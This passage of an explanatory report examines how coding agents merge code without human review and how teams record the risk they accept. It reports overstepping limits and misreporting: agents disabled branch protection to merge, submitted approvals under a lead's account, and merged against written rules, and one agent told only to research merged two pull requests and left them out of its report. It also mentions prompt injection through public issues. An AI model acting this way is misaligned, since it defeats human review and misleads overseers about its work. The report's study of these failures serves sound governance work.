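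The 192 approvals from the engineers' accounts aren't a clean comparison group either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. In a short survey, one engineer described using agents to read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checking the findings and deciding what to post. Asked whether they read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

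A person's approval can mean that they read the code, or that they checked what an agent found in it. Checking only the agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. Both engineers thought their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. One found a test that had passed on GitHub but failed in three of five runs on their own machine.

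GitHub can't record a conditional approval. The same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both merged through Manji's account without the fix. If the engineer had requested changes instead, branch protection would have blocked both merges.

### How merges got around the gate

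Agents could turn off the review rule because Manji's account had permission to change it. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later another session removed it, and nine pull requests merged before the rule came back. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during a security repair the team had logged as an emergency, scripts turned off enforcement for administrators before individual merges and turned it back on immediately afterwards.

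During the transition period, 17 merges broke the company's rule, 16 into main and one into production. Thirteen got approval afterwards and four never did. Manji expects an auditor to treat those two groups differently because CC8.1's points of focus allow for emergency changes. Under SLSA's continuity rule, each violation on main would also have restarted the company's record for that branch.

Anyone who looked at the settings before or after one of these merges would have found the protection in place. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, and Bashi AI's plan didn't include API access to the organisation's audit log. Manji found the changes in the transcripts and in the team's own change log.

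That log also contained false test results. On 1 October, the merge script recorded four pull requests as having passed their tests, but three had failed and the fourth had no test run that started before its merge. After somebody re-ran a failed job, the script had read the pull request's combined status instead of the required check on the head commit. Branch protection would have stopped the merges, but enforcement was off for the emergency, so the script was the only safeguard left. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main, so the code may have been fine. The team has since corrected the script.

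Merges into unprotected branches caused a different problem. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below. An engineer approved all eight on 14 October. An agent then merged the upper seven with a single command, one after another from the top down, in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so six of the seven were merged with approvals that referred to an older version. Tests for those six started 8 to 11 minutes later.

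This didn't break the company's rule, which covered only main and production, and the tests all passed in the end. When the combined change of 1,325 lines reached main, GitHub cancelled the old approval, the engineer approved the new version, and the tests ran before the merge. Checking only the combined change is reasonable, but an auditor who exported the history would see seven merges by the technical lead, six of them with approvals for code that had since changed. The auditor also couldn't tell from the record whether the engineer read the combined change as carefully as its parts.

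Written instructions did little to prevent any of this. In August an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests and didn't mention the merges in its report. Manji's team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents between 21 September and 8 October. Three had a technical mechanism behind them, seven had a partial one, and the other 35 existed only as text, which works only if a later session receives the file and follows it. These counts are approximate because a model helped classify the corrections and nobody independently checked its classification.

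These weaknesses predate coding agents, since people have long shared passwords and written faulty scripts. But agents at Bashi AI ran these routines many times a day, so they constantly ran into weaknesses that a person might have encountered only occasionally.

### What an auditor would see

Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to test the changes that reached production. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 agent-submitted approvals were for changes that had reached production. He thinks an auditor would read them as approvals by the technical lead. In a random sample of 25 of the 263 merges, about seven would depend on an agent-submitted approval, and nothing on GitHub would distinguish them from the others.

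He proposes that companies disclose agent-submitted approvals in their system description, the part of a SOC 2 report where management explains how its controls work. They should also be able to show that a person with authority was responsible for each decision. No auditor has assessed Bashi AI's evidence or this proposal. The proposal still seems right, because an auditor who learns about the agents from the description can decide what to test, while one who discovers them halfway through the audit may start to doubt the other records.

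The study covers one repository and a team of three, and its enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji ran the agents, held the administrator rights and chose which incidents to include. He also manages the two engineers he surveyed. Claude helped him analyse the data and write the paper. He has little obvious reason to exaggerate failures in his own controls, and the pass and fail results come from GitHub's records. But the 27% figure from Bashi AI can't be used to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

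### Separate identities for agents

The obvious remedy is to give agents their own accounts, so that GitHub records their approvals under their own names. Manji cites another project that did this in October 2026 after finding the same problem.

A separate account isn't enough, because the GitHub permission that lets an agent open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The shop's agent could still approve an engineer's change, and the approval would count. Manji's solution is to list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval for every merge. Agents could then comment, open pull requests and even merge, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule. Only people could change branch protection.

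The agents would also have to be unable to use people's own logins. An agent running on a developer's laptop may be able to use any account the developer has signed in to there. For the same reason, an agent's note that Manji approved a change is weak evidence that he did. Evidence of a person's decision has to come through a channel the agent can't use.

Manji's checklist for other teams has eight items. Bashi AI had only one of them in place during the study, which is that merge tools should read the named required check on the head commit and never a combined status. The other seven are proposals that the company hasn't tested as continuing practices:

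- Give each kind of agent its own identity, require approval from a human code owner, and let only people change protection settings.
- Require someone other than the person or agent who made the latest push to approve it.
- Put the agent session's identifier in every review and merge message.
- Decide which branches the gate covers, and protect intermediate branches too if merges into them need evidence.
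- Run the gate test on a schedule and report the results for each branch. Manji has run it once.
- Log every change to branch protection with its author and reason, and keep a history of what the required check contains.
- Ask reviewers from time to time what they read and what they leave to tools.

The second item might have blocked some of the 71 approvals, because Manji's account sometimes both made the last push and approved it. Those pushes only brought the branch up to date with main, and he hasn't tested whether GitHub would count them. The rule also leads to extra approvals. In the gated phase, which combines the transition and enforced periods, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed, and 29 of those changes were updates from main. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort, so the extra approvals may add little except another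 entry in the record.

Three days after the last day of the study's data, agents at Bashi AI were still using Manji's account, and the branches used for stacks were still unprotected. Manji plans to put the first four items on the full checklist in place before the auditor tests the company's controls, and to describe the agent-submitted approvals in the company's SOC 2 system description.

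## How do teams limit and record the risk they accept?

A team that lets agents merge code without human review takes on some risk, even if nobody writes it down. Safeguards reduce this risk but rarely remove it, and what remains is called residual risk. It becomes accepted risk only when a named person with the authority to decide chooses to keep it. A default that nobody chose doesn't count as a decision, as Mikhalev points out. For example, the online shop has accepted a risk if its agent merges changes to the help pages because the head of engineering agreed to that. The risk is the same if the agent can merge them only because nobody turned on branch protection, but in that case nobody has accepted it.

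### Who can accept a risk, and for how long

The US government has a formal procedure for accepting the risk of running a system. Control CA-6 in NIST's catalogue, reproduced by the website ATO Pathways, requires a designated official to authorise a system before it starts operating and to update that authorisation at set intervals. Older guidance on the same control, reproduced in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, describes authorisation as a management decision in which a senior official explicitly accepts the risk to the organisation, individuals and other organisations. The official must oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work the system supports, so whoever accepts the risk will have to deal with the consequences.

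The official also needs evidence of how well the safeguards work. In the last public draft of an earlier edition of its risk management guidance, NIST called for an assessment of this, updated whenever the safeguards change. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) has since replaced that edition. Providers that sell cloud services to the government must also describe which types of change would affect the risk, so that the official can approve those types.

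ISO 27001, the information-security standard that Intercom follows, also leaves the decision to people. Each risk's owner must approve the plan for treating it and accept the risk that remains.

A small team doesn't need a federal procedure, but it can copy the main parts by recording who accepted the risk, what evidence that person saw, and when the decision expires. A warning in a project's README file (its introductory page), such as "Agents maintain this code, use it at your own risk", may be useful to readers, but it records none of these. It also doesn't show that anyone weighed the risk or will act if it grows.

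An exception that nobody owns is worse, because it looks like a decision. *ADR-005 Github Standards Branch Protection*, from the British Ministry of Justice, describes how such exceptions can spread. The ministry required approvals on every main branch, but the rule didn't suit every team's way of working, and many teams were "accepting non-compliance". The ministry changed the rule, which was probably better than leaving it in place, since a rule that many teams ignore makes it hard to tell a considered exception from neglect. The case predates the question of agents merging code, but agents would give teams more reasons to want exceptions.

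Companies can also delegate the decision to accept risk. According to Clinton, teams at Anthropic may approve their own project's security review if Claude rates the launch as low risk. This saves the security team's time, but the people accepting the risk are then the ones who want to launch, and the only outside opinion comes from a model.

### Estimating the loss

A simple formula helps to separate the parts of the risk. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from NIST, ISO or any of the companies:

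expected loss per week = N × p × (h × d + F)

N is the number of unreviewed merges a week, and p is the share of them that are harmful. h is the harm such a merge does each hour it stays in effect, and d is the number of hours until someone reverses it. F is the one-off harm that even an immediate reversal can't undo.

Suppose the shop's agent makes 50 unreviewed merges a week and 1% are harmful, so the shop can expect one bad merge every two weeks. Each bad merge costs $100 an hour in refunds and lost orders for 24 hours, and does an average of $2,000 of permanent damage, for example by sending customers' details to the wrong supplier. The expected loss is 50 × 0.01 × ($100 × 24 + $2,000), or $2,200 a week.

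If the shop improves its rollback and cuts d from 24 hours to one, the loss falls to $1,050. Even an instant rollback would leave a loss of $1,000, because the supplier would still have the customers' details. Faster rollback reduces harm that builds up over time, but it doesn't reduce F, which covers the irreversible effects of a push, a release or an email.

The same formula gives a rough value for review. If a colleague takes 15 minutes per change at $100 an hour, reviewing all 50 costs $1,250 a week. If that review caught half of the harmful changes, it would save $1,100 a week and roughly break even. But if the permanent damage averaged $20,000, as it might for changes to payments, the same review would save $5,600. This is a good argument for reviewing some kinds of change and not others.

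The hardest number to find is p, since reverts are only a rough guide to harm. Two standard measures of software delivery depend on knowing whether a release caused a problem in production, which can't be determined from a repository. *Maintenance mode*, the software company Plain Concepts' documentation for its agent system, therefore lists both as not collected instead of guessing from failed tests.

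The formula also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. An average loss of $1,000 a week could come from small losses every few days or from one $52,000 loss a year, which could close a small shop. The formula treats harmful merges as unrelated, although an agent that misunderstands a rule may repeat the mistake in twenty changes before anyone notices. Whoever accepts the risk should look at the worst plausible week as well as the average one.

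### What each safeguard reduces

Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* makes a similar distinction without a formula. It ties the risk of an agent's action to where the change lands, how easily someone can reverse it and how quickly it affects users. Editing a README file has little effect, while editing the folder of workflow files can affect every later test and release. These are the terms that common safeguards lower:

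| Safeguard | What it lowers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | p and F, and usually N | Mistakes in the permitted files |
| Cap on merges | N | The harm from each bad merge |
| Feature flags | d, once someone notices the problem | Changes outside the flag, and whatever the code has already done |
| Staged release | h, and sometimes F | The full defect for the first customers |
| Short-lived credentials | F, if somebody steals them | Misuse before they expire, and ordinary bugs |
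| Faster rollback | d | All of F |

Scope limits reduce risk the most because they can keep an agent away from changes with a large F. A cap on merges is easier to get around. If a team allows ten merges a day, the agent can combine five small changes into each one. This stays within the cap but raises p and makes each merge harder to revert cleanly. A cap therefore also needs a limit on how much each merge can change.

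Staged release, which gives a new version to a few customers first, can also help less than it seems to. If 5% of customers get the new checkout page, the rate of harm, h, falls by 95%. But if the shop learns about defects only from complaints, the first complaint may take about 20 times as long to arrive, and the total harm by then would be much the same. Staged release works when the shop automatically compares orders from customers on the new and old pages instead of waiting for a complaint.

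### Written limits and enforced limits

A safeguard lowers the risk only if it is in force. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes how a written safeguard failed in Whelk, a server and set of apps that Grazier builds with agents and no other people. Between 20 July and early November, the repository received 2,364 commits, 1,551 of which listed a model as co-author.

Whelk's instructions file contained a rule that agents never merge. On 24 September an agent merged a change anyway. Four days later Grazier enforced the rule through a server permission, and the server now rejects any agent's attempt to merge with "permission denied". By mid-November no agent had merged again.

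By contrast, Grazier never enforced a second written rule. In August he told the agents not to write comments in the code, and seven weeks later there were about 1,200 new ones. He thinks each was a small, defensible exception. In his experience, agents follow a written rule until they find a good reason to break it in a particular case, and they usually find one.

This is one developer's account of one repository, and Grazier doesn't say what the agent merged in September or whether it did any harm. But the account fits the lesson Clinton drew from Anthropic's incident-response agent and what happened at Bashi AI, where written corrections did little to restrain the agents.

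Some limits on agents are stated as rules but not technically enforced. Apache Magpie is a set of instructions and tools that help the maintainers of open-source projects use agents. Projects can add their own settings, but these must not weaken Magpie's basic safety rules. Apache Magpie (2026), the security model published by its maintainers, states that a language model applies this restriction by interpreting the settings, and that no code enforces it. Magpie also doesn't support switching off an agent's confirmation prompts for most tasks that change something, but nothing detects when someone does.

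Plain Concepts' policy is otherwise careful but has a similar weakness. Staff outside engineering can request small changes to an app. One agent writes the change, and another merges it after the checks pass. A triage agent first blocks any request that concerns security, data storage, infrastructure or other technical fundamentals, even if the request is small, clear and easy to test. Refusing whole categories is wise, because allowing "small" security changes would soon lead to arguments about what counts as small. But the triage agent still has to recognise the category, and it may miss a security change that is described as an improvement to the login page.

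The permitted categories include business rules and formulas, so the shop's tax fix could be merged without an engineer seeing it, unless the triage agent decided that tax was a dangerous area.

### The case for keeping the gate

Some teams automate nearly everything before the merge but leave the merge decision to a person. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes how the two founders of a startup called Vycari do this. Overnight, an agent picks the oldest ready GitHub issue, writes the code and opens a pull request. An AI reviewer, Greptile, comments on the change, and the agent works through the comments until the change scores five out of five. In the morning, Hutchison decides whether it is good enough to ship.

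The gate gives the founders a reason to let the agent do more of the earlier work. It also limits what the agent attempts. Most of the issues come from other agents, and an issue belongs in the queue only if a cheap model could fix it that night without clarification. The founders label larger features so that the pipeline skips them, and a person builds those with an agent.

Hutchison adds that in public repositories, the rule against agents merging code also makes up for weaknesses in the pipeline, though this is easy to miss. He probably means that anyone can post an issue with hidden instructions there, as they could at Cline. A person who reads the pull request may notice that the agent did something nobody at the company wanted, but by then the agent has already acted on the instructions.

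Reading the morning queue takes up some of the founders' time. Hutchison points out that every hour they spend on routine work is an hour they can't spend on decisions only the two of them can make. Grazier calls himself the bottleneck by design, since Whelk moves only as fast as he can carefully read. He considers that limit correct for an app that will hold people's private data. To make it bearable, he works on one branch at a time, keeps each under 1,500 hand-written lines, and expects a change to merge on the day it opens. He has also forbidden the agents to suggest ways for him to check less of their work, such as sampling.

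He may not be able to read that much carefully, since Whelk averaged about 22 commits a day and 1,500 lines is a lot. Hutchison's pull requests reach him with a clear description, passing tests and a perfect score, which may make a plausible mistake harder to suspect. The people in Dissanayake's experiment missed most of the hidden defects in much shorter programs. A team that keeps the gate still has residual risk to record, because the person who makes the decision may not have understood the change.

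Grazier's panel of reviewing agents can report a problem but can't decide that it is acceptable. That division would also work for a team that drops review for some changes, because a person can accept the risk of a whole category of changes in advance.

### A worked record

Security teams already have formats for decisions about accepting risk. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, numbers the risks of coding agents and lists a treatment for each. The third risk is uncontrolled changes reaching production, and its treatment includes required approvals and sandboxes that stop agents from pushing to protected branches. AWS says automated checks alone might be enough for many low-risk paths. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* suggests a table in which a leader sets a level of autonomy for each kind of action, based on how serious a mistake would be and whether someone can undo it.

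Neither a treatment nor an autonomy level is an acceptance, since someone still has to decide that the remaining risk is tolerable. Here is how the invented online shop might record that decision:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Merge its own changes to help pages, page styling and new tests, without human review |
| What is excluded | Checkout, tax, payments, login, customer data, database changes, outside packages, workflows, existing tests, the merge rules and this record |
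| Evidence | From 5 October to 27 November 2026, people reviewed 400 changes of the permitted kinds and found two that would have harmed customers |
| What rollback does not cover | Wrong advice that customers have already followed, leaked passwords, emails sent by a test |
| Safeguards | A separate account for the agent, human code owners for every excluded file, credentials that last one hour, at most ten merges a day and 200 changed lines per merge, and a weekly human review of five merges chosen at random |
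| Owner | Ruth Keller, head of engineering, who controls the refund budget and can revoke the agent's access |
| Stop thresholds | Any harm to customer data or payments, or three harmful merges within four weeks |
| Decided, expires | 30 November 2026, 26 February 2027 |
| New decision needed if | The model changes, the agent gets a new tool or permission, the list of permitted files grows, the shop promises customers human review, or the owner leaves |

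During the trial, people still reviewed every change, so the evidence doesn't depend on counting reverts. Of 400 changes, reviewers stopped two harmful ones (0.5%) that would otherwise have merged. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.8% (the 95% Wilson interval). Reviewers also miss some harmful changes, so the actual share was probably higher than the share they caught.

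The shop can check whether that uncertainty matters. Suppose a bad help page costs $5 an hour, stays up for 48 hours and does $60 of permanent harm, for a total of $300. At 50 merges a week and a harmful share of 0.5%, the expected loss is $75 a week. If the shop doubles the top of the range to allow for missed defects, the share becomes 3.6% and the expected loss $540 a week. Reviewing all 50 changes would cost $1,250, so dropping review looks reasonable even at the higher share. The calculation would give a different result for the checkout page, which the record excludes.

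If 0.5% of merges are harmful, the shop would reach its stop threshold of three bad merges in 200 about 8% of the time by chance. If 2% are harmful, it would reach the threshold about 76% of the time. The threshold should therefore catch a fourfold increase fairly reliably while rarely stopping the agent when the rate hasn't risen. Vercel's 1% limit on reverts of unreviewed changes serves the same purpose. Harm that nobody finds doesn't count toward the threshold, so the record also includes a random sample, as Anthropic's process does.

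A threshold in a document could fail the way Grazier's merge rule did. The shop should set its merge service to stop merging when the count reaches three or the expiry date passes. The agent can't read that service's credentials, and only Keller should be able to restart it.

### Records that teams have published

Real public records of this kind are rarer and less complete. Alien Brain Trust's *The Agent Trust Problem* (2026) explains why a small company gave an agent write access to its repository after two days of debate. The agent drafts marketing posts, and the task takes three minutes when the agent does all of it, compared with 15 minutes of a person's time. The company lists four risks under the heading "The Risks We Accepted": the agent might commit a password, overwrite important files, flood the repository with commits, or write something strange because of a bad prompt.

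Each risk has a mitigation, such as a scanner that blocks recognisable keys. But the company doesn't describe the remaining risk, which is what it has accepted. For instance, a scanner can miss a password in an unusual format. The post also doesn't name an owner or set an expiry date for the accepted risk.

Parts of the company's account conflict. It says only people can merge, but then describes an agent that reads the approval and takes the next action, "merge or update". It also says the agent's team can write to only one folder, but GitHub's team permissions normally cover a whole repository, so it isn't clear what enforces the limit. These gaps matter little here because a person reviews every post before it merges, but they would matter more in a record that allowed unreviewed merges.

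Mikhalev's record covers a bigger risk. He links his choice to work without required reviews and checks to decision 16 in a public log, so anyone who uses his code can find out that the rules are missing on purpose and who made that choice. He has also reduced one of the resulting risks. GitHub's standard recipe for Dependabot can merge an update whose tests have failed, but he uses a workflow that can't start until the tests have finished.

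Bob's written merge policy is more detailed, and it comes with a monthly audit of how often the agent merges its own work. The agent's script refuses to merge a change when it can't tell whether the change qualifies. However, the script counts a skipped or neutral test run as a pass, so the log may show "all tests green" when some tests never ran. The policy also has no expiry date and doesn't set a number of bad merges that would suspend it.

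It is less clear how the agent got this authority. According to Bob's *Earning Merge Authority*, the agent asked its human partner, Erik, for permission to merge a list of low-risk types of change, including fixes to the test workflows. Erik replied "Continue." But the policy published in March reserves changes to the test configuration for Erik. His one-word reply doesn't show whether he meant to approve every type on the list, whether he had considered the risk, or how long the permission should last.

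Magpie has the most careful record of the four. Its maintainers have "deliberately not implemented" a mode in which agents merge without a human. They also disclose that their own repository's main branch requires passing tests but no approving review. The security model therefore lists a change that no second person has reviewed among the ways an attacker could reach Magpie's users. It gives the exact version of the code it describes and labels each claim as coming from the project's documents, a maintainer's dated confirmation, an assumption or a reading of the code. Other teams could easily copy those labels. A team that writes "the agent can't reach production" should know whether somebody tested that or only inferred it from a settings page.

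Companies that sell agents publish lists of risks, which can help a team write its own list. GitHub, for example, warns that administrators can lose track of what Copilot's agent is doing, and it links each of the agent's commits to the session that produced it. A team can use these links as evidence in its record of accepted risk. But GitHub can't accept the remaining risk for its customers, because it doesn't know what their code does.

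### How records fail

Evidence goes out of date when the model changes. The shop's 400 changes came from one model with one set of instructions, and a new version may make different mistakes or take actions the old one never took, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did after its upgrade.

Repeating the trial after every upgrade may be impractical. If a new model arrives every two months, the results of an eight-week trial will be out of date almost as soon as it ends. A shorter trial would be too small to detect a modest increase, as Intercom's pilot was. The shop could stay on the old model for a while if its supplier allows that. Otherwise, it could switch to the new one and have people review every change for the first week or two, then a large sample. This would probably reveal a drastic change in behaviour, though it wouldn't measure the new rate precisely.

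Renewal can also become a habit. After a quarter without incidents, Keller may extend the exception's end date without checking anything, and after four such quarters the exception may seem normal. An absence of incidents is fair evidence if people have been sampling the merges. If the weekly sampling stopped in January because everyone was busy, incidents may simply have gone unnoticed.

A temporary exception with no end date has a similar problem. Magpie's maintainers don't require approvals "while the marketplace work iterates", and that work could go on for years. It's better for permission to lapse unless the owner provides new evidence, so that the exception ends if people forget about the record.

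The metrics a team chooses can add to the pressure. Bob's monthly audit tracks how often the agent merges its own work, and its post lists a higher rate as the next goal. The audit is partly meant to catch a flood of trivial changes, but the merge rate doesn't show whether the merges were good. A renewal based on that rate could expand the agent's authority just because the agent had used it often.

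The most serious failure is to accept a risk that falls on someone else. Under NIST's older guidance, officials accept risk to individuals and other organisations, but they work for a government and have a public duty to weigh it. Keller has no such mandate from the shop's customers. She can accept the risk that the shop will have to pay refunds, but she can't really accept, on a customer's behalf, the risk that their home address will leak. At a minimum, the shop should count customers' losses in h and F as well as its own, and a change that could expose their data shouldn't qualify for an unreviewed merge just because the shop's share of the loss is small.

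Publishing the record of accepted risk helps people decide whether to rely on the software, and it is more useful when they have an alternative. Magpie's plugin marketplace delivers unsigned code straight from the main branch, but the project also publishes signed releases that cautious users can choose instead. Customers of an online shop can't choose an older, reviewed checkout page, and most will never read the shop's engineering policies.

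Outside maintainers have even less say. Bob's policy sensibly keeps the agent from merging its own changes into other repositories unless Erik grants authority for each one, but the people who run those repositories also need to agree. An agent takes up their time when it opens pull requests, even if it merges nothing. Nobody had asked Anaconda's maintainers whether they were willing to spend that time.
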